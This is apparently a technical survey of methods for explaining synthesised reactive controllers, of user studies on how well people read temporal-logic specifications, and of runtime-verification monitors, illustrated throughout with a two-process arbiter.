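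A tree also repeats a subtree wherever the same decisions recur, which a BDD can avoid by merging branches. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) combines the two by taking conditions from a tree, such as "temperature at most 20", and using them in place of bits in a decision diagram.

For large systems, even good exact trees tend to be too complex for people to follow, so Kinská and colleagues give up some performance. They work with Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to its possible next states with known probabilities. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of the best achievable value, for instance the highest possible probability of reaching a goal. The tolerance is guaranteed because a model checker computes the tree's value before the tool returns it.

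In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south instead. The older version of the tool produced an exact tree with 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result, such as those for places the robot never reaches, reduced this to 21. With ε = 0.001 the tree had five nodes, and its route is easy to remember: go up to the top edge, right to the border, then down. This is slightly riskier than the best route because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up. With ε = 0.01, nearly half of the benchmark trees shrank to a single node, which prescribes the same action everywhere.

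If the engineer installs the small tree as the controller, she can read exactly what will run. But the guarantee applies only to the value from the starting state. In states that the system rarely reaches, the tree may choose badly, and if its chosen action is unavailable, it picks an available one at random. A supervisor is most likely to step in when something unusual has happened, and the system may well be in one of these states then. The method also needs probabilities, whereas the arbiter's specification must hold for every sequence of requests, so no state can be ignored for being rare.

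### Marking what the specification left open

An engineer who can read a program may still not know which of its decisions came from her specification. A coverage check is meant to identify them by changing one output in one state of the finished machine and testing whether the machine still satisfies the specification. If the change causes a violation, the specification covers that output. Otherwise, the specification left the choice of that output to the synthesis tool.

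In the arbiter's table, both grants are off when the machine is idle and there are no requests. Switching g1 on in that case would violate none of the three formulas, so the specification does not cover this output. When the machine is idle and only process 1 makes a request, switching g1 off would lose the request, so the specification covers that grant.

The check is less helpful when both processes make a request at once. The table outputs g1 first and then serves process 2. Switching g1 off loses process 1's request, and switching g2 on as well breaks mutual exclusion. Either change violates the specification, so the check would report nothing, even though an arbiter that served process 2 first would be just as correct. Finding that arbiter requires changing several outputs together.

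The alternating arbiter has two states and two grants, and changing any one of its four outputs either turns both grants on at once or leaves one process without grants forever. The specification therefore covers the arbiter completely by this measure, but an engineer who took full coverage as a sign of a complete specification would be misled. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a variant based on causality, which looks for outputs that depend on each other. In the alternating arbiter, the choice to begin with g1 forces g2 in the other state.

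Skeletons, which Finkbeiner and Torfah introduced in 2016, deal with such cases more directly. A skeleton is a machine in which every output is on, off or open. "Open" means the specification permits implementations with either value in that state. In Kress-Gazit and Torfah's skeleton of a request-driven arbiter, the outputs of the initial state and the decision to serve process 1 first are open. These are the two places where an engineer might want to add a formula.

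A skeleton loses some information because it marks each output separately. For example, it can mark both grants as open in the initial state even though the specification forbids switching on both at once. She also can't tell from the marks which open choices matter. The departments probably don't care whether the arbiter may grant an idle printer, but they could complain about the order of service.

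### Adding one property at a time

In *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) explain a program by building it in stages. The tool starts with a machine that satisfies part of the specification. When the engineer adds a property, the tool repairs the machine with as few changes as possible. Each change either gives a state a different output or redirects a transition to a different state, which may be new.

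The tool then justifies the repair. It finds a trace on which the old machine violates the specification and selects from the repair a minimal set of changes that removes this trace. It applies these changes and repeats the process on the resulting machine until it has accounted for the whole repair. The explanation lists each set of changes in order, with the trace it removes.

The example starts with the alternating arbiter, which grants access to process 1 in state A and to process 2 in state B. The new property forbids granting access without an open request.

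| Change | Trace that justifies it |
|---|---|
| State A gives no grant | Nobody makes a request, but both processes keep receiving grants |
| With no requests, the machine stays in A | Nobody makes a request, but process 2 keeps receiving grants |
| If only process 1 makes a request in A, the machine moves to a new state that grants it | Process 1 keeps making requests, but only process 2 receives grants |
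| If both make requests in A, the machine moves to a second new state, which grants process 1 | Both make requests at once, but only process 2 receives grants |
| If process 1 makes a request in B, the machine moves to that second new state | The processes take turns making requests, but only process 2 receives grants |

The engineer can check each row by following a short trace, without having to keep the whole machine in mind. The repair in the first row removes process 1's only grant, so the repair in the third row has to give it a new one.

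The real output is longer than this illustration. In the experiments, new states started out blank, so the tool also had to fill in their outputs and transitions, and the same extension of the two-process arbiter took 10 changes. Going from two processes to three took 19 changes and 288 seconds, while an ordinary synthesis tool built the three-process arbiter in 26 seconds. The longest successful explanation, for an AMBA component, had 22 steps and took 973 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the ordinary tool. The tool timed out after two hours on 7 of the 27 benchmarks, and the ordinary tool failed on the same 7. In all but two of the other 20, every change had its own trace.

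Such an explanation describes how a machine differs from its predecessor, so the reader has to understand the predecessor first. It is also not unique, because several traces can justify the same change. An engineer who wrote the specification and adds properties herself can follow each change as it is made, but a supervisor who arrives later gets a list of 22 repairs to a machine that has since been replaced. He may find the final machine easier to study.

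### What one part has to do

All of these methods present the whole program or its history. Nazari, Amini and Raghothaman (2025), in *How Does my Circuit Work?*, instead describe what a single part must do for the rest of the circuit to still meet the specification. This description, which they call a subspecification, covers every permissible behaviour of the part, not only the one that the tool happened to produce.

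If the rest of the request-driven arbiter stays unchanged, the part that produces g2 has this subspecification: g2 must be off whenever the rest of the arbiter grants process 1, and after each request from process 2, g2 must be on at that step or a later one. The part may therefore leave g2 on while the printer is idle, although the existing version switches it off. An engineer who wants to simplify the part can use the subspecification to see which changes are allowed.

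Nazari and colleagues mostly study latches, the one-bit memory cells of a circuit. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Remove the latch and treat its signal as an additional input that could take any value.
2. Write an LTL formula that describes everything the remaining circuit can do.
3. Combine it with the specification and translate the result into an automaton that accepts exactly the correct executions.
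4. Erase all signals except the circuit's inputs and the latch's signal, and simplify the automaton.

The result has to be an automaton because LTL cannot always express it. In one small circuit, a latch must be off at every even step and may be on or off at odd steps, and no LTL formula over these signals expresses this.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 13,208 components from 545 synthesised circuits, each with fewer than 100 components. It finished within ten minutes for 11,453 of them, and took less than a second in 57 per cent of cases. The subspecification was smaller than the original specification in 75 per cent of cases, but more than ten times as large in 7 per cent. These size comparisons are rough, since they compare the number of states in an automaton with the number of symbols in a formula.

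### What the user study compared

These figures, like the counts of cycles, tree nodes and repairs, measure properties of the explanation, not how well readers understand it. Finkbeiner and Klein plausibly argue that fewer cycles make a machine easier to understand, but their experiments count cycles and don't test understanding. Brázdil and colleagues compare numbers of nodes, and Baumeister and colleagues report the number of changes and the running time. Nazari and colleagues also gave the explanations to people and marked their answers to questions.

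The researchers recruited 18 graduate students, 16 of them doctoral, in computer science, electrical engineering and industrial engineering. After an introduction to temporal logic and subspecifications, every student answered all five questions on a quiz correctly. Each student then did at least one task with subspecifications and at least one without. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so that nine students attempted each task with subspecifications and nine attempted it without them.

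The circuit in the first task was in effect an arbiter with a deadline. It had two requests, i and j, and two grants, x and y. It had to give each request its grant at the same step or the next, and never have both grants on together. The circuit had only two latches, a and b, but its equations were hard to work with. For example, the next value of a was (i ∧ j ∧ ¬a) ∨ (¬i ∧ j ∧ ¬a ∧ b).

Students had to judge whether the circuit would still be correct if one of the latches behaved differently, and to justify their answers. For example, if j comes on only at the second step and someone forces b to stay on throughout, the circuit never grants the request. A student with the subspecification could follow its automaton step by step and see it get stuck at the third step, where b has to be off. A student without the subspecification had to simulate the circuit from the equations and compare the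 result with the specification.

Students with subspecifications scored 94 per cent on this task, and students without them scored 3 per cent. Most of the second group could not simulate the circuit at all. Some skipped questions after spending a long time on them, and others guessed.

The second task asked students to explain what particular parts of a circuit had to do. Subspecifications helped here too, but only four of the nine students who had them gave the complete requirement on the hardest question. None of the nine students without them did.

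The third task was to repair a faulty circuit by changing one latch. All nine students with the subspecification found a repair, eight of them by keeping the latch permanently on. Only one of the nine without it succeeded, after about eight minutes. Another question was about a component where no change could repair the circuit, and students with its subspecification averaged 92 per cent.

Nazari and colleagues report a 17-fold improvement in the accuracy of students' answers with subspecifications, but the paper does not show how they calculated this figure. The first task alone would give a ratio of about 31. The percentages are more informative than either ratio because the baseline is close to zero, so one more correct answer without subspecifications would change the ratio a great deal. The baseline was low partly because answers also needed a sound justification. A student who only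 had to guess "correct" or "incorrect" would be right about half the time.

The effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with nine students per group. But the study shows only that subspecifications are better than raw equations, because the comparison group had the equations and the specification. It did not compare subspecifications with a decision tree or a simulator, and a simulator would have removed the step that most of the students got wrong in the first task. The three researchers marked the answers themselves, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 between their marks. The participants were students who had just shown that they understood the basics of temporal logic, and the circuits they worked on were very small. A supervisor needs to be able to read specifications to use a subspecification, because it is a specification itself.

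## Whether people can check the specification instead

The synthesised arbiter for three processes has 15 states, but its specification takes only a few lines. If a tool guarantees that the program meets the specification, a supervisor could check the specification instead of reading the program. Researchers often assume that people can check specifications this way. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic specifications as interpretable. Three of the papers cited social science research in support, and none had tried its specifications on anyone besides its authors.

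Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) had already given reason for doubt in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*. They found that people make many of the same mistakes when reasoning about formal specifications as they do with logical statements in ordinary language.

### Misreading a single formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. They asked participants to decide whether a trace satisfies a formula, translate formulas into English, and write formulas for English sentences. The participants were students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of them working in formal methods.

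The students got 23 to 24 per cent of the translations into English wrong, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Both groups made more errors when writing formulas in the same rounds, with the students getting 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. An engineer who makes this mistake with the arbiter writes r1 → F g1 instead of G(r1 → F g1). The shorter formula covers only a request at the first step, so if process 1 makes its first request at the second step, the arbiter may ignore it forever.

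Another mistake is harder to spot. The task was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state", and a popular wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red). It seems to say that the red light comes on at some point and stays off afterwards. Consider this trace:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off |

The trace satisfies the formula even though the light is on twice. F only requires some step to satisfy the part in brackets, and step 3 does because the light is on there and never again. The formula doesn't restrict earlier steps. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires the light to be off at every step before that one. The trace violates this version because the light is on at step 1 and again at step 3.

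Four researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports the same mistake by 14 people, some of whom were taking part in a symposium for specialists in temporal logic over finite traces. The 24 respondents from that event and their research groups made mistakes in 34 per cent of the formulas they wrote, 20 per cent of their descriptions and 8 per cent of their judgements about traces, though some were short of time.

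Training seems to help. In the same study, students on a synthesis and planning course answered 92 per cent of the earlier study's questions correctly after a lecture on LTL. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, have since built a tutoring program around the known mistakes.

A synthesis tool won't catch such a mistake, and a model checker may not either. An engineer who writes the program by hand and checks it against the formula may have put the same misunderstanding into both, in which case the model checker will find no counterexample.

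### Judging a whole specification

Deciding whether a whole specification rules out everything a supervisor wants ruled out is harder than putting one formula into English. Siu and colleagues tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a logic related to LTL that describes quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's position. STL operators have time limits, so a formula can require a robot to stay clear of an obstacle for the first 20 steps.

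The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw a map and a specification of how the blue team would move, and had to choose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
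- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The 62 participants came from the general public and formal methods research groups. After a tutorial with practice questions and feedback, each judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from a set of 60. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The researchers paid for each correct answer and offered a bonus for the best score.

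Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who called every one valid without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent, slightly better than the average participant.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were short. People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28).

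Participants also tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. An engineer could make the same mistake with the arbiter by picturing only the request-driven version and approving the three formulas without thinking of the alternating one.

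Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those without a background in formal methods were very slightly more confident when they were right. The 13 with such a background were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. A supervisor who asks an expert whether a specification is sound therefore learns little from how certain the expert is.

Siu and colleagues conclude that formal specifications are not inherently interpretable, and they ask their field to stop claiming that they are without evidence. They don't treat 45 per cent as an estimate of how well people would do in real work. The task was new to all the participants, and even experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Operators of a real system would also have some idea of how often its specifications are right, and more to lose from a mistake. However, real specifications could well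 be harder to check, since those in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the result is no reason to give up explaining systems through specifications, but that researchers need to work on how they present them.

### Asking people to work through examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy from teaching research, which has found that students often learn more when they have to do something with the material. In their game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. A model checker could answer the question in this game because winning is easy to define formally, but winning stood in for the kind of intention that nobody has managed to write down.

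The 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid, so the chance level was 50 per cent. The control group simply answered. Before answering, the other two groups had to draw routes for the agent that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a monitor checked each route against the specification and rejected any that broke a rule.

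| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group did better than chance, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only 13 to 15 people per group remained after the researchers excluded those who had given up. Accuracy was higher than in the first experiment, but the game was different and there was one fewer answer to choose from, so the increase doesn't show that people had improved.

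The routes participants drew may help explain their wrong answers. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the specification. But when the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They could follow the rules, but drawing three winning routes doesn't show that no losing route exists. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it.

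Hurley and colleagues note that they tested only a single session, in an abstract game, with many complete novices, while much of the evidence for this teaching method comes from courses lasting a semester or more. They suggest that a tool might find the edge cases and show them to people automatically.

### Showing people where the candidates disagree

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool that does something close to this. It is called PICK, and it starts from the problem of turning an English description into a formal expression. Instead of one translation it produces several, and it finds out which one the user means by asking about concrete cases. It works in five steps:

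1. The user describes what she wants in English.
2. A language model proposes several formal versions, typically about four. The tool groups together those that mean the same.
3. The tool looks for cases that some candidates accept and others reject. For LTL a case is a trace. To separate candidates A and B, it computes which traces satisfy A but not B, or B but not A, and picks from those.
4. The user sees two cases at a time and accepts or rejects each, or says that she is unsure.
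5. The tool updates its votes and returns to step 3, until one candidate or none is left.

If the user accepts a case, every candidate that accepts it gets a vote in favour and every other candidate gets a vote against. If she rejects a case, the candidates that accept it get a vote against and the others get no vote, so a candidate cannot win only because others were voted down. A candidate is eliminated after two votes against, so one mistaken answer is not enough to remove it.

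Suppose the candidates are the two formulas for "exactly once". Every trace that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the wrong one, so the tool can show one trace that satisfies both and another that satisfies only the wrong formula, such as on, off, on and then off forever. Without having to know what F means, the user can see that the light is on twice in the second trace and reject it. After another rejection of this kind, the tool eliminates the wrong formula.

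Prasad and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers with some programming experience. The first two studies used regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and access-control policies (rules about who may do what with which document or machine). One group of 50 chose from a list of candidates without help. Two more groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list in view and one without it. The figures are the percentages of participants who reached the right answer.

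| Problem | Chose from list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with b in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting policy | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Grading policy | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Technology policy | 46 | 60 | 64 |

Both groups that judged examples did significantly better than the first group on the words, the dates and the accounting policy. Only the group without the list did significantly better than the first group on the times, and only the group with the list did on the grading policy. Neither group differed significantly from the first on the other two problems, and the two groups that judged examples did not differ significantly from each other on any problem.

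The first problem shows how a single example can help. In the group that chose from the list, 19 people picked a pattern that accepts only words of even length. The word "aba" reveals the mistake, because it has a b in its only even position but the pattern rejects it. Experience did little to prevent mistakes, as none of the 13 people in this group who said they often used regular expressions got both the words and the dates right.

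The candidate formulas in the LTL study came from participants in the two misconception studies and included wrong ones. Fifty crowd workers, who were not expected to know any LTL, judged traces without seeing a formula. They reached the correct formula in 56 per cent of cases, whereas the LTL-trained participants in the earlier studies had written a correct one in 43 and 44 per cent. The crowd workers' advantage was clear for "exactly once" but not significant for the other two problems.

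However, this comparison favours PICK because the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, while the crowd workers only had to narrow down a set of three, seven or nine that always included a correct one. Even at 56 per cent, many results were wrong. People who got the right answer typically judged between 8 and 16 traces per problem, which is manageable for one formula but would be tedious for a specification with dozens of formulas.

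### Why examples are easier to judge

To approve a formula, a person has to consider every behaviour it allows, and there may be infinitely many. A trace shows only one behaviour, so the department head who can't read the arbiter's formulas can still look at a morning's requests and grants and say whether she would be happy with them.

The tool also searches for awkward cases, a task Hurley and colleagues had left to their participants. Recognising a bad case is generally easier than thinking one up. Prasad and colleagues show examples in pairs because psychologists have found that people notice small differences better when they see similar things side by side.

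People still tend to approve when they are shown examples. When Siu and colleagues re-analysed the first misconception study, they found signs that people had more trouble recognising a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it. In PICK, a user who accepts every example will favour the most permissive candidate, which is the wrong one of the two "exactly once" formulas.

Some users made the opposite mistake and rejected correct candidates. In the access-control study, a correct candidate was always available, but people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate as people who chose from the list. This mistake is safer, since a user left with no candidates knows that she has to try again. But it also makes the result for dates a little less impressive, because rejecting everything was the right answer there.

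The method doesn't depend on language models, and Prasad and colleagues suggest using it for classical synthesis too, because it restores a check that synthesis removes. When one person writes a program and another writes its specification, a disagreement between the two can reveal a mistake in either. A synthesised program always agrees with its specification, so an engineer could instead produce several variants of the arbiter's formulas and ask the departments to judge traces on which the variants differ.

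### Errors that all candidates share

A tool that looks for disagreements between candidate specifications is not designed to show cases on which they all agree. Suppose it has four versions of the arbiter's specification, and none of them forbids grants without requests. The versions may differ about deadlines or about who goes first, so the examples will be about those questions. A needless grant might appear in an example by chance, and an attentive user might object. Otherwise she ends up with a single candidate that fits all her answers and still permits the alternating arbiter.

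All the candidates in the date problem were wrong, but in different ways, so it doesn't test this situation. One expected two-digit years, another accepted 99/99/2024, and two rejected 31 January. Examples that separated the candidates could therefore expose each of them. But language models trained on similar material may well make the same mistake, especially one that is common among people.

The obvious remedy is a more varied set of candidates. PICK can take them from several models, alter them mechanically, or add versions that contain known misconceptions. If only one version of the arbiter's specification includes G(g1 → r1), PICK can produce a trace with a needless grant for users to judge. Users can also add their own examples, and PICK can keep generating examples after only one candidate is left.

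Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go much further and consider every formula up to a given size, as many as 5.1 million at once. Their program keeps one formula as its current guess, finds a trace that another formula classifies differently, asks for a verdict on that trace and discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. They prove that it finds a formula equivalent to the intended one if one exists within the size limit and the program compares its guess with all remaining formulas. It succeeded on all 36 test formulas, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial traces. But the answers came from a simulated teacher that already had the intended formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who misjudge traces or haven't decided what they want.

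Even a search through millions of formulas is limited to the signals the engineer has named. Traces of the original arbiter contain only requests and grants, so none of them can show that a grant went to a printer that had run out of paper. The engineer would have to add a signal for paper before anyone could object to such a grant.

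## Asking a running system whether its specifications hold

People find it easier to judge a trace than a formula, and a running arbiter produces a trace, so nobody has to invent one. A program called a monitor can compare that trace with the specification as the trace grows. Researchers call this runtime verification.

Unlike a model checker, a monitor examines only the execution taking place. It needs no model, so an engineer can attach one to a chip whose design she has never seen, but it provides no information about other executions. LTL formulas describe infinite traces, whereas a department head who asks whether a running arbiter is meeting its specification has only the steps so far, so any answer has to allow for everything that may still happen.

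### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, keep the formulas of LTL and change the possible answers. In their semantics, LTL3, the verdict on a formula φ after a finite trace u is:

- satisfied, if every endless continuation of u satisfies φ
- violated, if no endless continuation of u satisfies φ
- undecided, in all other cases

One example is a program that must not start any parallel threads before it has finished initialising, written as ¬spawn U init. If a thread starts first, the verdict is "violated", because nothing the program does later can repair the mistake. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is "satisfied" whatever happens afterwards. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "undecided". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to call the program correct or incorrect before there was any evidence.

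In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that these verdicts are permanent, so once a formula is satisfied or violated, no later step can change the answer. The verdict also comes as early as possible, because it depends on all continuations and doesn't require the bad event to have happened.

### Building a monitor

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor from the formula in five steps:

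1. Translate φ into an automaton that accepts exactly the endless traces satisfying φ, and translate ¬φ into a second automaton.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which it can still accept some endless trace.
3. Turn both into automata for finite traces, with the marked states as accepting states. The first now accepts u if some continuation satisfies φ, and the second accepts u if some continuation violates φ.
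4. Make both automata deterministic and run them side by side.
5. Output "violated" if the first automaton rejects the trace, "satisfied" if the second rejects it, and "undecided" if both accept. Then merge equivalent states.

For mutual exclusion, G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), the first automaton has a single state with a loop that it can take while at most one grant is on. At the first double grant, it has no available transition and rejects the trace. The second automaton accepts traces that contain a double grant. Any finite trace could still be extended to include one, so this automaton never rejects. The finished monitor therefore has two states, "undecided" and "violated", and none for "satisfied".

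Steps 1 and 4 can each make an automaton exponentially larger, so the worst case is as bad as for synthesis from full LTL. In practice the monitors tend to be small. Bauer and colleagues tried the method on 97 LTL specifications that other researchers had collected from real applications. For 54 of them, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula. The other 43 each gave a one-state monitor that always outputs "undecided". Engineers can generate monitors from their own formulas with *LTL3 Tools*, the free program that came out of this work.

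### A faulty arbiter, step by step

Suppose that the request-driven arbiter from the start of this report runs on a chip, and that the chip develops a fault at step 4. Four monitors follow the trace:

- Exclusion: G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), the two grants are never on together.
- Response: G(r2 → F g2), process 2 eventually gets a grant after every request.
- Deadline: G(r2 → (g2 ∨ X g2)), process 2 gets that grant at the same step or the next.
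- First grant: F g1, process 1 gets a grant at least once.

| Step | Requests | Grants | Exclusion | Response | Deadline | First grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | r1, r2 | g1 | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| 3 | none | g2 | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| 4 | r2 | none | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
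| 5 | none | none | undecided | undecided | violated | satisfied |
| 6 | r1 | g1, g2 | violated | undecided | violated | satisfied |

At step 2 both processes make a request, process 1 gets its grant, and the last monitor has finished. Process 2 has to wait, but its grant comes at step 3, within the deadline. At step 4 the chip does not grant a request from process 2, which is still allowed because the grant may come one step later. When no grant comes at step 5, the deadline monitor reports a violation. At step 6 the chip finally gives process 2 a grant, but it also gives one to process 1, which violates mutual exclusion.

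Before step 6, the exclusion monitor could not have reached "satisfied", however long the system behaved correctly. The response monitor would have stayed at "undecided" even if process 2 had waited for a year.

### Formulas that never get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* for a formula if no finite continuation of it leads to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces, so a verdict always remains possible. The response formula is not monitorable, because every finite trace is ugly for it.

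*Claim.* After every finite trace, the verdict on G(r2 → F g2) is "undecided".

*Proof.* Take any finite trace u. First continue it with g2 on at every later step. Each request in u then has a later grant, and each new request gets one immediately, so the formula is true. Now continue u differently, with one request from process 2 at the next step and g2 off forever. That request never gets a grant, so the formula is false. The two continuations disagree, so the verdict after u is "undecided". Since u could be any finite trace, the same holds for everything that extends it. Every finite trace is therefore ugly, including the empty one, and the formula is not monitorable. ∎

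The same argument works for GF p, and so for every liveness assumption and every liveness goal in a GR(1) specification.

A formula can be monitorable but never get a verdict in practice. Mutual exclusion is monitorable because a double grant could come at the next step, but a correct arbiter will keep its monitor at "undecided" forever. With a safety property, a supervisor can at least take a long run without a verdict as good news, since a trace on which the monitor stays undecided forever satisfies the property. This is not true of all monitorable formulas. Bollig lists F p ∨ G r as an example. Let it mean that a technician comes at some point or the printer works at every step. If no technician ever comes, the formula is true if the printer never breaks down and false if it does, but the monitor stays undecided forever in both cases.

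Combining formulas can also hide the ones that monitoring cannot check. The conjunction of the three original arbiter formulas is monitorable because a double grant at any time would violate it. Someone who tested only the conjunction would conclude that monitoring works and would not notice that two of the three formulas never get a verdict. Running a separate monitor for each formula avoids this.

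### Deadlines, open requests and provisional verdicts

The most direct remedy is to set a deadline. "Process 2 gets its grant within one step" is a safety property, and the monitor detected its violation at step 5. Choosing the number of steps is difficult. If the engineer adds the deadline to the specification and synthesises the arbiter again, a violation means something has broken. If she adds it only to the monitor, the monitor may raise alarms about an arbiter that is slow but correct.

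Even without a deadline, a program can list the obligations that remain open. At step 5 it could report that process 2 made a request at step 4 and hasn't yet received a grant. This is a fact about the past, so no later step can make it false. The supervisor can then decide whether one step is too long to wait. For the arbiter, the program only needs to store the step of each process's oldest unanswered request.

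*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) splits "undecided" into two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false". The new logic, RV-LTL, keeps any final verdict that LTL3 gives. Otherwise it evaluates the formula as though the run had ended at the current step, so any "eventually" that has not yet been satisfied counts as false, and any "always" that has held so far counts as true. In the faulty arbiter's trace, the response formula is presumably true at steps 1, 3 and 6, when no request from process 2 is open, and presumably false at steps 2, 4 and 5.

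These verdicts give the same information as the list of open requests, except for the waiting time. The word "presumably" is also misleading, because the verdicts are not forecasts. For GF g2, the verdict is "presumably true" exactly when g2 is on at the latest step. The alternating arbiter satisfies this formula by construction, but its provisional verdict would change at every step forever.

### Degrees of satisfaction

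For quantities such as distance or temperature, a monitor can also report how close the system came to a violation. Signal temporal logic (STL), the logic in which Siu and colleagues had people judge game plans, supports this through a measure called robustness. Tumova and colleagues give the rules:

- A condition of the form "μ ≥ 0" has the current value of μ as its robustness.
- "Not φ" has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
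- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values.
- "Always φ" has the smallest value of φ over the time interval.
- "Eventually φ" has the largest value of φ over the interval.

The formula is true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and must get within 1 metre of its charger in the first four seconds. A monitor measures both distances once a second.

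| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Distance minus 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Distance to charger (m) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 minus distance | −3.0 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The "always" requirement has robustness 0.1, the smallest value in its row, and the "eventually" requirement has robustness 0.3, the largest value in its row. The two requirements combined have robustness 0.1, the smaller of the two. If the person is 0.4 metres away at second 5, the robustness of the "always" requirement drops to −0.1, meaning the robot has broken the rule by 10 centimetres.

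The 0.1 describes second 3, while the margin at second 4 is 0.3, so a supervisor deciding whether to step in now should see both. The robot may have been closer than 0.6 metres between two measurements. The value for "always" cannot rise as the run continues, so 0.1 is the best result the robot can still achieve. If one requirement is in metres and another in percentage points of battery charge, the smaller of the two numbers means little until someone chooses a common scale.

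The arbiter's signals are either on or off, so mutual exclusion has no margin of this kind. The arbiter's timing does have a margin, and Tumova and colleagues mention a second measure, temporal robustness, for delays. For example, if the deadline is five steps, a grant that comes after two steps has three steps to spare.

### Warnings before a violation

The robot's margin fell from 1.5 to 0.4 in the first two seconds. A monitor that extended this trend in a straight line would have wrongly predicted a violation at second 3. The robot instead slowed its approach and then moved away. Warnings based on trends need a model of how the system moves, or they will produce false alarms.

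A monitor can sometimes report that a violation is certain before it happens. Suppose an arbiter must give each of two processes its grant exactly one step after its request, and must never have both grants on together. If both processes make a request at step 4, the arbiter can no longer meet all three requirements. A monitor for the conjunction reports the violation at step 4, one step before anything visibly goes wrong. Three separate monitors would all still be undecided at that point, so it is worth running a joint monitor alongside them. The early report can confuse a supervisor, because the trace up to step 4 shows two requests and no mistake. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends this anticipatory approach to a logic for systems whose parts run concurrently.

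Neither kind of warning helps with "infinitely often", because no finite trace can show whether such a requirement holds. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) therefore uses monitors that output an estimate between 0 and 1. Its example is a vacuum cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. An ordinary GR(1) controller may stop visiting any of the rooms if a single door stays shut, or may even block a door itself.

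Krishna and colleagues prepare a library of strategies in advance, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy visits as many rooms as possible through its doors and never prevents the other doors from opening. While the robot runs, one monitor per door estimates whether that door will keep opening. At each step the robot picks a strategy at random, with a higher probability for those that fit the estimates better.

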